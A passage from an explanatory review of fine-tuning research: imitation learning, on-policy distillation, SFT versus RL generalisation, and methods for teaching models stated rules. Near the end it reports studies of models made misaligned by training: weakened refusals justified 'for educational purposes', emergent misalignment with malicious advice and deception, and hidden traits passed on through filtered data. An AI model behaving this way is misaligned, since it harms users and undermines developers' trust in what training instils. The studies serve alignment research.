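More demonstrations of the same kind may not help, because they show the same successful path again. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting labels where the learner goes instead. Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

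1. Train a policy on the demonstrator's recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator which action they would take in each one.
4. Add the answers to the dataset and train a new policy on all of it.
5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

For the refund assistant, staff would read transcripts where a lookup failed and write the next step themselves. Ortega and colleagues proposed a similar method for demonstrators who know a hidden fact.

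With enough rounds, DAgger finds a policy whose extra cost is at most about uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error rate of the best policy on the situations collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over right after it. If staff can fix a mistyped order number with one more lookup, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. If the assistant sends money to the wrong person, u may be large because even staff may be unable to recover it. In the worst case u is as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the quadratic one.

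Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. A person demonstrated the steering, and each round of training added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. With ordinary cloning, the kart fell off the track just as often after extra laps, because the person's laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, it almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The cloned policy often got stuck right up against an obstacle, a position the program had never been in, and training on more recordings did not fix this. DAgger added those positions to the training data. Its policy travelled an average distance of 2,980 on stages about 4,250 long. The average was 3,030 when the planner controlled a shrinking share of the play in the early rounds. Without the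 planner's control, much of the early data showed Mario stuck in one place.

The gain was smaller in a handwriting task, where the model identified a word one letter at a time, using its previous prediction as an input. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6 per cent accuracy, and DAgger gave 85.5 per cent. A wrong prediction did limited damage because the model still received the image of the next letter.

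### A guarantee that does not worsen with length

Asking the demonstrator does not help in every task. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that the performance gap between the learner and the demonstrator can still grow with the square of the number of steps, T, even if the learner may ask about every situation it visits. In their worst case, knowing the right action in one situation does not help the learner find the right action in another, so it cannot work out what to do where it has no label. The theory can be more favourable for neural networks, because they apply what they learn in one situation to others.

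Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning with log loss, the loss that SFT uses. For a demonstrator who always takes the same action in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

extra cost ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π| / δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent, and R is the range of the total reward. The number of steps does not appear. With a million possible policies, 10,000 demonstrations, δ of 0.05 and a reward of 1 for success, the model's success rate is at most 1.4 points below the demonstrator's, whether the task takes ten steps or a thousand. (A real network can represent far more than a million policies.)

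The proof counts whole attempts instead of steps. The model and the demonstrator follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whichever of them is acting. An attempt with no disagreement loses nothing, and any other attempt loses at most R. Log loss adds up over the whole demonstration, so minimizing it limits the chance of any disagreement.

An error rate per step gives a weaker limit on the chance that an attempt contains a mistake. If the rate is 0.001 over 100 steps, that chance could be as low as 0.001, if the model gets every step wrong in one attempt out of 1,000, or as high as 0.1, if each mistake falls in a different attempt. The quadratic bound is therefore correct when only the error rate per step is known, but training with log loss can provide a better guarantee.

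That guarantee depends on several assumptions.

| Assumption | What it excludes | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can represent the demonstrator's policy | A small model copying a much larger one, or a demonstrator who sees more than the model | The remaining error can again be multiplied by the number of steps |
| The model uses the same parameters at every step | A separate policy for each step | The bound grows with length, and methods such as DAgger can help |
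| The total reward has a fixed range | Tasks in which every step adds its own cost | The cost grows in proportion to length, but no longer with its square |
| The demonstrator is deterministic | Demonstrators who vary their actions | Error falls with √n instead of n, so high accuracy takes many more demonstrations |
| Training finds the policy with the lowest loss | Training that stops early or gets stuck | The proof does not apply |

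Language models satisfy the second assumption because a transformer applies the same weights at every token. The first is harder to meet. In the team's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner had the same architecture as the demonstrator, and its shortfall did not grow with length. The shortfall did grow in a third task, where a transformer had to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order. The team attributes this growth to longer sequences needing a more complex policy, and their measure of the demonstrator network's complexity also rose with length.

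Foster and colleagues also prove that no method of asking the demonstrator beats log loss for every set of policies that meets these assumptions, though asking can still help greatly in particular tasks. In a two-step task they construct, the demonstrator's first action is very hard to predict, but any error is easy to correct at the second step. A learner restricted to recordings must learn the first action, while DAgger only has to learn the correction.

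### Demonstrators who err at random

Foster and colleagues' guarantee compares the model with the demonstrator as recorded, including mistakes. A developer usually wants a model that follows the demonstrator's rule without the mistakes. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*. At each step, their demonstrator follows the intended rule with probability 1 − η and otherwise takes an action drawn from a noise distribution. The learner has to match the intended rule using only the noisy recordings.

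If the intended rule is deterministic, the number of demonstrations that their bound calls for grows in proportion to

(1 + η) · (1 − η)^−(T + 2)

With 5 per cent noise and 100 steps, the second factor is 187 and the whole expression is about 197. An agent learning a hundred-step task might therefore need nearly 200 times as many demonstrations as the same formula gives without noise. For a single refund decision, the expression is only about 1.2, so a few mistakes by the staff who gave the demonstrations matter little.

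A slip affects the rest of a recording. Only about one recording in 169 (0.95¹⁰⁰) contains no noise. In the others, the demonstrator continues from a place the error-free rule might never have reached, so what follows may contain little information about the right path.

This calculation gives an upper limit on what the learner needs. Sriraman and colleagues also construct a task in which part of the increase is unavoidable. The factor there is η(1 − η)^−(T + 1), or about 9 in the same case. Both results leave out constant factors, so neither 9 nor 197 is a precise forecast. The growth is better established, because 100 more steps multiply either figure by about 169. It occurs even if the learner knows how often the demonstrator errs and what the errors look like. Ordinary SFT does not use this information and trains the model to reproduce the errors.

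Feedback on the learner's own path avoids the problem. If the learner acts and the noisy demonstrator only names an action at each step, 5 per cent of the labels may be wrong, but a wrong label doesn't change where the learner goes next. The factor that converts the learner's mismatch with the noisy labels into its distance from the error-free rule becomes (1 + η)/(1 − η)², or 1.16, at any length. The learner still has to make that mismatch small. The number of rounds the team's general algorithm needs grows with T², which is far slower than exponential growth. If the intended rule is deterministic and the noise is limited and spread over many actions, the number of rounds need not grow with length.

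### On-policy distillation, step by step

On-policy distillation applies this idea to language models, with a teacher model in place of the human demonstrator. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, describe its purpose as closing the gap between fixed demonstrations and the histories a model meets in use. One round works like this:

1. The student, which is the model in training, writes its own answer to a prompt.
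2. The teacher reads the prompt and the student's answer. At each position, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given what the student has written so far.
3. Software measures how far the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's at each position.
4. Training adjusts the student to reduce the average difference, treating the text it wrote as fixed.
5. The updated student answers new prompts.

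*Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) shows that SFT on a teacher's answers is a simpler version of this procedure. In SFT, the teacher writes the text, and the student trains on the token the teacher picked at each step instead of the teacher's probabilities for every possible token.

Developers usually measure the difference in step 3 with a KL divergence, which they can calculate in either direction. Forward KL averages over the teacher's probabilities and reverse KL over the student's. Suppose the teacher gives "escalated" a probability of 0.9 and "refunded" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.01 and 0.99. Forward KL pushes the student's logit for "escalated" up with a strength of 0.89, the gap between the two probabilities. Reverse KL multiplies its correction by the student's probability, so the push is only 0.07. A student that almost never escalates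 would therefore learn to escalate slowly from reverse KL.

The method requires a teacher that can respond throughout training, so a file of old replies isn't enough, and staff couldn't label millions of tokens. The student must also generate new text in every round. In one of Sriraman and colleagues' experiments, a run with on-policy feedback took about 24 hours, compared with about three for SFT, although the team attributes the gap to an inefficient setup.

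The teacher's feedback also has to be good in the situations the student reaches. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) states this condition and points out another difference from SFT. Developers can check recorded answers and keep only the correct ones, but token-by-token feedback passes on everything the teacher does. That feedback can also be fragmentary. After a failed lookup, the teacher might favour "Let" as the next word without ever showing the whole repair. *Step-Level On-Policy Distillation* (2026) has the teacher write longer continuations of the student's text. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, this raised the success rate by 13.4 points over ordinary on-policy distillation and also beat SFT.

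In self-distillation, the teacher can be the same model with extra information in its prompt. The shop could give one copy of the assistant the written refund policy and train another copy, without the policy, to match the first. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model learned facts this way. But in its own experiments, on synthetic tasks with a fixed teacher and reverse KL, students picked up skills but not knowledge. The weak push on improbable tokens may be part of the reason, since a student seldom writes a fact it has never learned.

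On-policy training changes the text that follows a prompt, but the developer still chooses the prompts. If none of them concerns a purchase 31 to 45 days old, the teacher has no chance to correct an assistant that puts the cutoff at day 45.

### Noisy teachers in practice

Sriraman and colleagues compared SFT with two kinds of on-policy distillation. In the standard kind, the student samples each token according to its predicted probabilities. In their version, NAIL, the student always picks its most probable token. They tested both kinds with forward and reverse KL divergence.

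The first task was to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 7, writing the running total at every step. The original teacher was almost perfect. To make it noisy, the team replaced each digit with a random one 20 per cent of the time and, after the first wrong total, made all later digits random. Only about 0.3 per cent of the noisy demonstrations were fully correct. Models trained on them with SFT learned nothing useful, while both versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy.

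Standard on-policy distillation also failed. In the experiment, the teacher's advice became random after any wrong total in the student's text, even one caused by sampling an unlikely digit. When the student always wrote the most probable token instead of sampling, more of its text stayed correct and the advice stayed useful. The team made the advice random after an error as a pessimistic model of how one mistake can spoil a chain of reasoning. A real teacher might correct a wrong total, so the experiment probably overstates how badly the standard method would do.

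Without noise, SFT learned fastest, as Foster and colleagues' theory suggests. When the team varied the length and the noise, SFT got worse once most recordings contained an error. In some intermediate cases, though, a little noise helped, perhaps because the recordings then included unusual situations.

The second task used problems from GSM8K. The student was Gemma3-270M, which solved 9.09 per cent of them before training, and the teacher was Gemma3-1B. The team made the teacher noisy by raising its sampling temperature, which flattens the token probabilities without changing their order. The teacher solved 59.89 per cent of the problems at a temperature of 1, but at 4 it wrote strings of random characters and solved none.

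With the better teacher, all the on-policy methods clearly beat SFT, and those using forward KL reached about 40 per cent, whereas on the addition task SFT did best without noise. One likely reason for the difference is that the student is about a quarter of the teacher's size and may be unable to represent its policy, which would break the first assumption in the table. With the noisy teacher, SFT and standard on-policy distillation ended at zero, while NAIL rose above the student's original score. A teacher that never finishes a correct solution can still rank possible next tokens usefully if the text so far makes sense.

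### Changing only who writes the text

Comparisons between SFT and on-policy methods usually change several things at once, including how much the student learns from each token. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, changed them one at a time. In every condition, they trained the student to match the teacher's full probability distribution for each token, on text written by either the teacher or the student. The off-policy condition therefore gave students more information per token than SFT does. In the main experiments, the students were Llama models with 1 billion parameters, the teachers had 8 billion, and the tasks were medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning.

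The best average accuracy was 72 per cent with text from the student and 73 per cent with text from the teacher. The direction of the KL divergence mattered more than the source of the text. With forward KL, accuracy was 71 to 73 per cent in every condition, while with reverse KL it ranged from 35 to 72 per cent depending on the other settings.

On-policy text didn't protect older abilities either. At the lower of two learning rates, average scores on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points. At the higher rate, which was five times as large, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points regardless of the text's source.

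Students trained on their own text did better on harder problems. The team trained students on arithmetic puzzles with three numbers and tested them on puzzles with four. Accuracy was 10 to 15 per cent higher for students trained on their own text, whether the training used forward or reverse KL. But after further training with RL on four-number puzzles, the best students were ones that had learned from the teacher's text, even though their accuracy was near zero when RL began.

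The teachers' answers in these tasks averaged only 94 to 135 tokens, so errors had few tokens over which to compound. The team also tried mathematics problems with answers averaging 622 tokens. On-policy training with reverse KL scored highest on these problems at the lower learning rate, but the team ran each condition only once.

In another test, Piskorz and colleagues told the teacher to reason in Spanish and checked whether the student did too. Students switched almost completely to Spanish in every condition except on-policy training with reverse KL, where they mostly kept to English. The researchers think this happened because the teacher also gave English continuations a reasonable probability when the student had already begun in English, so the student could match the teacher without changing language.

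## When fine-tuned models do generalise

Shortcuts, hidden facts and compounding errors all suggest that SFT copes badly with new situations. Many researchers sum this up with the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. Later experiments reproduced the gap between SFT and RL, then closed much of it by changing the demonstrations while keeping the ordinary SFT loss.

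### Changing the rules of a card game

Chu and colleagues used two tasks. In the card game, the model gets four cards and must write an arithmetic expression that equals 24, using each card once. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With the cards 2, 2, jack and queen, the right answer changes from 10 + 10 + 2 + 2 to 11 + 12 + 2 ÷ 2. In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through real streets. It trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and had to use "left" and "slightly right" in the test. In both tasks the prompt stated the new rule, so the model only had to read and apply it.

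The team first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with SFT, then continued with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of compute for each. The navigation figures below are the share of single steps the model got right.

| Test with the new rule | Starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as an image | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
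| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

SFT made the model worse at every new rule. In text navigation, the starting model already handled "left" and "right" well, so SFT removed an existing ability. RL's gains in the card game were small, and they depended on a checker that told the model when an answer was wrong and let it try again. Accuracy on the new rule rose by 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 points with one.

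Changing the cards' appearance had a similar effect. Training on black suits with SFT lowered accuracy on red suits from 23.6 to 13.7 per cent, while training with RL raised it to 41.2 per cent. RL still needed some SFT first, because the untuned model's rambling answers earned no rewards. RL also failed when the model had already had too much SFT and kept applying the training rule.

Comparisons in other fields mostly favour RL too. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reproduced an earlier robotics experiment in which policies succeeded about 75 per cent of the time in unfamiliar conditions after RL and 55 per cent after SFT. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that RL after SFT helped most on data unlike the training data. An exception is *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026), which studied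 tool calls in several languages. With each method at its best point in training, SFT got 67.4 per cent of calls fully right on one test set and RL got 55.3 per cent.

### Prompts that never change

In experiments like the card game, every training prompt states the rule in the same words. Text that never varies cannot help a model predict which answer comes next, so the model can reduce the loss without using it. Suppose every prompt for the refund assistant included the sentence "We refund purchases up to 30 days old". The assistant could learn the cutoff from the replies and ignore the sentence. It would then go on refunding 20-day-old purchases even if the shop changed the limit in the prompt to 14 days.

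Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this explanation with the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on correct moves called "up", "down", "left" and "right", then renamed the moves in the prompt, for example to the numbers 1 to 4. Both models' success rates fell to zero. When the prompt gave the new names but the software accepted only the old ones, Qwen solved 93 per cent of the puzzles and Llama 90 per cent, almost as many as with the original prompt. This showed that the models could still play but kept using the old names.

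The team then varied the prompts during training. In Sokoban, each example named the moves with four random words. In the card game, the face cards took different values in different examples, such as 8 for all of them or 7, 8 and 9. Separately, the team replaced bare answers with worked reasoning. These are the success rates for Qwen:

| Training | Sokoban, original names | Sokoban, random symbols | Cards, face cards = 10 | Cards, face cards = 7 | Cards, face cards = 11, 12, 13 |
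|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, fixed prompt | 98% | 0% | 61% | 25% | 6% |
| Answers, varied prompts | 91% | 84% | 78% | 70% | 7% |
| Reasoning, fixed prompt | 100% | 22% | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 100% | 96% | 93% | 89% |
| Short SFT, then RL | 90% | 55% | 93% | 87% | 80% |

Varied prompts resolved the failure on renamed moves, but on the rule from the original card game (the last column), varied prompts alone left Qwen at 7 per cent. Lin and colleagues' conclusion that varied prompts resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported is therefore too broad. The number 7 had appeared on ordinary cards throughout training, but no value above 10 had. The model had apparently learned to read the value of a face card, but it could make 24 only from numbers it had practised with. It managed larger numbers only with worked reasoning.

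SFT with both changes beat RL in every column. Part of this success came from RL, however, because another model, Qwen3-8B, generated the worked reasoning after RL training on the same two tasks. The team also selected the checkpoint with the highest average test score from each training run, which makes all the results somewhat optimistic.

### A dip before the gains

Researchers may also have stopped training too soon. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned the base model Qwen3-14B on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. Qwen3-32B generated the solutions, and software kept only those with correct answers. The table gives averages over three training runs.

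| Training so far | Competition mathematics | Coding | Graduate-level science | Following instructions | Length of coding answers (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% | 800 |
| A quarter of a pass | 24.3% | 15.5% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 14,700 |
| One pass | 48.3% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 58.2% | 18,800 |
| Eight passes | 66.0% | 54.5% | 63.4% | 68.4% | 12,600 |

After one pass through the training data, the model was much better at mathematics and slightly better at coding and science, but worse at following instructions. After eight passes, it was better than the original at all four, which a study that stopped after one pass would have missed. Answer length may explain the dip. Early in training, the model had copied the length of its teacher's reasoning but often rambled without reaching a conclusion. Its answers on one general-knowledge test averaged 27,300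 tokens, close to the limit of 32,768, so many were probably cut off.

More training did not always help. With a high learning rate that never decreased, 16 passes lowered scores even in mathematics. Qwen3-1.7B, trained on the same data, did not fully recover from the dip. It ended slightly worse than it began in mathematics, coding and science, though it improved on some other tests. Its coding answers still averaged almost 29,000 tokens. In one solution it imitated checking by writing "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times without getting any further.

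The quality of the solutions also mattered. When Ren and colleagues used human-written solutions to the same problems, many of them short and missing steps, the 14-billion-parameter model's coding score fell from 37.5 to 20.4 per cent. Short solutions from Qwen3-32B raised it to 40.3 per cent. Surprisingly, training on long solutions to Countdown, a game of combining a few numbers to reach a target, raised the competition mathematics score to 41.7 per cent, while short solutions to real mathematics problems raised it only to 17.0 per cent. Countdown contains little mathematics beyond arithmetic, so the model seems to have learned to try something, check it and backtrack.

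The same habit may also have weakened the model's refusals. On a set of 300 harmful requests, the original model gave fully harmful answers 20.0 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning on short mathematics solutions raised this to 23.3 per cent, and fine-tuning on long ones raised it to 53.7 per cent, although none of the demonstrations concerned harmful requests. In its reasoning, the fine-tuned model often used phrases such as "for educational purposes" to justify answering. Ren and colleagues suggest that it had learned to persist through obstacles and treated its own refusal as one. They found these phrases by searching for listed keywords, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

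The same base model trained with RL on the same problems scored 44.0 per cent in coding, against 55.1 for SFT. This does not show that SFT is the better method, because the SFT model learned from a larger model's solutions while the RL model had only its own attempts, and the total computation differed.

### As many answers as RL gets

RL usually trains on more text than SFT. In a typical RL run, the model writes eight answers to each problem, while an SFT dataset might contain only one per problem. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this difference in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 benchmarks in other areas, such as science, planning and common sense. The base model averaged 33.8 and the RL model 43.8. For SFT, they used answers from the RL model, from the stronger Qwen3-14B, or from both.

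| Who wrote the SFT answers | One correct answer per problem | As many answers as RL used |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Half from each | 35.4 | 42.9 |
| RL model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

With one answer per problem, SFT scored below RL regardless of where the answers came from, and the best mixture the team tried reached 40.1. With about 138,000 answers, SFT roughly matched RL. The 0.6-point lead in the last row is best read as a tie, because it is about the size of the measurement error and the team trained each model only once. The two methods also tied on a second base model, Qwen3-8B, where SFT scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

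About 71 per cent of the answers in the larger datasets were wrong. Adding them to the correct ones still helped slightly, perhaps because most of their individual steps were sound. The source of the answers mattered more than their correctness. Even at full scale, training on Qwen3-14B's answers left the model seven points behind RL. The ordinary SFT loss could therefore match RL here, but only with plenty of text from a model that had already been trained with RL.

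The benchmark scores also exaggerate the gap in the one-answer condition. Two related multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+, account for over 70 per cent of the difference between RL and SFT, whichever model's answers SFT used. The model trained on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 1.1 per cent on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would score about 10 per cent. It probably failed to state its choice in a form the grader could read. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports a clear case of this problem, in which SFT on a single task lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average on a varied set of tests, while RL on the same task raised it. The lost points came from garbled output that the grader scored as zero.

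### Methods that nobody demonstrated

Including more answers per problem also adds more ways of solving it. Hou and colleagues had a language model label the methods in each answer and found 138, from factoring to colouring arguments. One answer per problem from the RL model covered 101 of them, and eight answers covered 132. Models trained on the larger sets used rare methods more often on other tests and solved more questions with them. When the team removed answers that used rare methods, a model trained on the rest tried those methods less. The range of methods in the training answers therefore affects what a model attempts, though the experiment doesn't show how much of the rise in scores it explains.

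Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, analyse the same issue mathematically. In their simplified model, a policy first picks a strategy z and then carries it out. After training, it uses only the strategies with the most support for the new problem x′:

support(z) = Σᵢ c(x′, xᵢ) · 1[z counts for problem i]

Here c measures how similar the model's internal features are for x′ and training problem xᵢ. In SFT, a strategy counts for a problem only if the demonstrator used it on that problem, whereas in RL any valid strategy counts.

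Suppose ten training problems, all equally similar to a new one, can each be solved by algebra or by trial and error, and the demonstrator always used algebra. After SFT the model uses only algebra, while after RL it uses both strategies in the proportions the base model favoured. If the new problem can be solved only by trial and error, the SFT model fails and the RL model sometimes succeeds. But if one of the ten training problems could be solved only by algebra, algebra would solve more of them than trial and error, and RL would drop trial and error too.

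So RL can also cause forgetting, as it did in the team's experiments. When Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B were trained with RL on the same mathematics problems, one model's score rose and the other's fell on many tests outside mathematics. Qwen's 16 answers to a question used 2.66 different strategies on average after RL, down from 3.24. SFT on solutions from Qwen3-32B helped Qwen on some tests of knowledge and planning but harmed Gemma on every test outside mathematics. According to Cheng and colleagues, this is because Qwen3-32B's strategies better suit a model from its own family.

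### What recurs and what still conflicts

Transfer improved most reliably when the training data varied the same things as the test, whether that was the name of a move, the value of a card or the method a problem needs. Lin and colleagues and Ren and colleagues both found that worked reasoning helped, provided the base model was strong enough to use it. Demonstrations close to the model's own writing also tended to work better. Yu and colleagues cite a case where solutions reworded by a language model worked better than human-written ones, even when the reworded solutions contained errors.

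The evidence on teachers is less consistent than this suggests. Ren and colleagues got similar results when they replaced Qwen3-32B with DeepSeek-R1, which comes from another developer. They also improved a 27-billion-parameter Gemma by training it on Qwen's solutions, whereas the smaller Gemma in Cheng and colleagues' experiment got worse. The larger Gemma was a base model, while the smaller one had already been through instruction tuning and so had more existing ability that fine-tuning could damage. The smaller one was also trained for only one and a half passes over its data, which by Ren and colleagues' account might be too early to judge.

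Studies disagree on whether repeating examples helps. With the number of training steps fixed, Ren and colleagues compared eight passes over 2,500 examples with one pass over 20,000. Repetition did better, scoring 59.9 per cent in science against 46.8 for the single pass. Hou and colleagues held computation roughly constant and found that repeating fewer answers did worse than using more distinct ones. The long solutions in the first experiment were unlike anything the base model wrote, so it may have needed several passes to learn to reason that way. Many of the answers in the second experiment came from a trained version of the same model, which would leave less to gain from repetition. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying both the number of passes and the source of the answers in one experiment.

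### A learned rule or a covered case

A model can score well on new cases because it learned the rule or because its training data included similar cases. Several rules can fit the same demonstrations, and broader data may only reduce the number of new cases where a wrong rule gives wrong answers. A test can distinguish these explanations only if its cases fall outside the range of the training data in a known direction.

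Random words in training and symbols such as "&" in the test have little in common except that the prompt defines them, so a model that solves 84 per cent of such puzzles must have learned to look up the names. The same kind of training failed on card values above 10, so the 70 per cent score on sevens came from the range of values covered in training. Training on worked reasoning extended to larger numbers, but even the best SFT version of Qwen solved only 29 per cent of puzzles with five cards instead of four, so it had generalised beyond the training cases but not to the whole game.

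The effect of the Countdown demonstrations on competition mathematics is harder to classify. They did not cover the test problems, but the base model had already learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining, and the procedure they taught may have helped it use that knowledge. InternLM2.5-20B, which started out weaker at mathematics, barely improved at it after training on the same demonstrations.

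For the refund assistant, a developer could write the limit into each prompt, vary it from 14 to 60 days across the demonstrations and compute the right outcome each time. Testing a limit of 45 days would mostly measure how well the demonstrations covered that range. Testing 90 days would show whether the assistant compares the number of days elapsed with the limit, and a policy such as "until the end of the following month" would show whether it can apply an unfamiliar kind of limit.

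### Traits that no example shows

Fine-tuned models can also learn more than their demonstrations contain. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code for users who had not asked for it. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that the models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure code did not behave this way, and models trained on the same insecure code mostly did not when the prompt presented the code as material for a security course. Because the insecure code was the same in both cases, its apparent purpose must have affected what the models learned.

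Several follow-ups suggest that a broad change is easier to learn than a narrow one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity that the model had before fine-tuning. Suppressing this pattern during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding it to the untuned model produced misalignment of up to 45.4 per cent. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried different learning schedules and found no strong run that fitted the narrow data equally well but behaved better elsewhere. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that the effect is ordinary generalisation from the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark that pairs each harmful dataset with a harmless control, considers the cause still unsettled because earlier studies used setups too different to compare.

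In a 2025 study, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. *Mechanist* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which researchers discard any output with a possible link to the trait and fine-tune a student model on the rest, starting from the same base model as the teacher. The student can then come to favour cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) quotes one student replying "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", but its title attributes the effect to fine-tuning with LoRA.

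Other work has found subliminal learning in more settings. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in all eight new fine-tuning tasks it tested and describes a method for detecting and preventing it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students also pick up traits related to the teacher's. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used a student trained on number sequences to interpret the prompts for an image generator, which then drew the teacher's favourite animal more often. A developer who read all of those sequences would have found no animals in them, but the team could identify the trait of nearly every student by examining its weights.

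## Adding the reasons to the demonstrations

A developer who knows the rule can state it rather than leave the model to infer it from outcomes. Once the shop has established that its staff refund purchases up to 30 days old, it can put that limit in the replies, in documents the model trains on before fine-tuning, or in written reasoning before each reply. All three methods use the same log loss and change only the text.

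### Three places for the rule

The simplest way to add the reasons is to include them in the replies. The one about the toaster could begin, "You bought the toaster four months ago, and we can refund purchases only up to 30 days old." The model must then predict the token "30." If it assigned equal probability to all 50 cutoffs in the earlier example, that token would have a probability of 1/50 and a loss of ln 50, or 3.9 nats. To lower that loss, the model has to learn the number, which the escalation alone doesn't reveal.

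However, if the number 30 appears in every reply, the model can learn to recite it the way it recites the greeting, without comparing it with the age of the purchase. A stated reason can also affect the decision only if the model writes the reason before the decision.

The shop could also leave the replies unchanged and first train the model on manuals, memos and articles about its refund policy. These documents aren't divided into prompts and answers, so the loss covers every token, as in pretraining. Fine-tuning on the replies then works as before, but it starts from a model that may already favour one of the many rules that fit the replies.

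The third method, deliberative alignment, adds reasoning about a written policy to each demonstration.

| Method | What the model trains on | Where the rule is when the model works |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons in the answer | Replies that state the rule | In the weights, and in the reply if the model writes it there |
| Documents first | Documents about the rule, then ordinary demonstrations | In the weights |
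| Deliberative alignment | Reasoning that cites the policy, followed by the answer | In the weights, and in the reasoning if the model recalls it |

### Reasoning over a policy that is no longer there

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught safety policies to its o-series models, which reason in writing before they answer:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
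2. Put the relevant part of the safety policy into the prompt with each request, and have the model reason and answer.
3. Keep the outputs that a reward model, which can also see the policy, scores highly.
4. Delete the policy from the prompts but keep the reasoning, and fine-tune the model on the result.
5. Continue with RL, using the same reward model.

Because step 4 deletes the policy, the model can predict reasoning that cites it only by learning what the policy contains. On-policy distillation can also transfer a policy from a copy of the model that is given it to a copy that isn't, but here the model trains on recorded text.

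OpenAI argues that a model trained only on labelled examples has to infer the standard behind them, which wastes data and puts decision boundaries in the wrong place. In one example, a user writes in a simple letter cipher to ask for a payment method the police can't trace. The model o1 decodes the request in its reasoning, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses. o1 refused more disguised harmful requests than GPT-4o did, and fewer harmless ones. But the two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the policy text.

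### Same cheese, different values

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested the document method more directly in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They had a language model write many documents discussing a model spec, which is a developer's written account of how a model should behave. They then trained other models on those documents before fine-tuning.

In a simple experiment, researchers wrote two specs that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. One attributed a preference for cream cheese over Brie to valuing affordable, accessible things, and the other attributed it to a preference for American culture. The researchers trained two copies of the base model Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about one of the specs. Both copies then went through SFT on the same chats, which expressed only preferences about cheese.

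The first model then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The chats fitted both values, just as the refund examples fitted both an age limit and a receipt rule. The documents determined which value each model generalised. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese chats showed the values less strongly. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that the documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, and that including both in the same documents wasn't enough.

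Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models from different developers. They wanted to know whether the documents changed what the models learned from the chats, or whether documents praising America simply made models more pro-American. If T is how often a model expresses the value, they calculated

T(documents and chats) − T(chats only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

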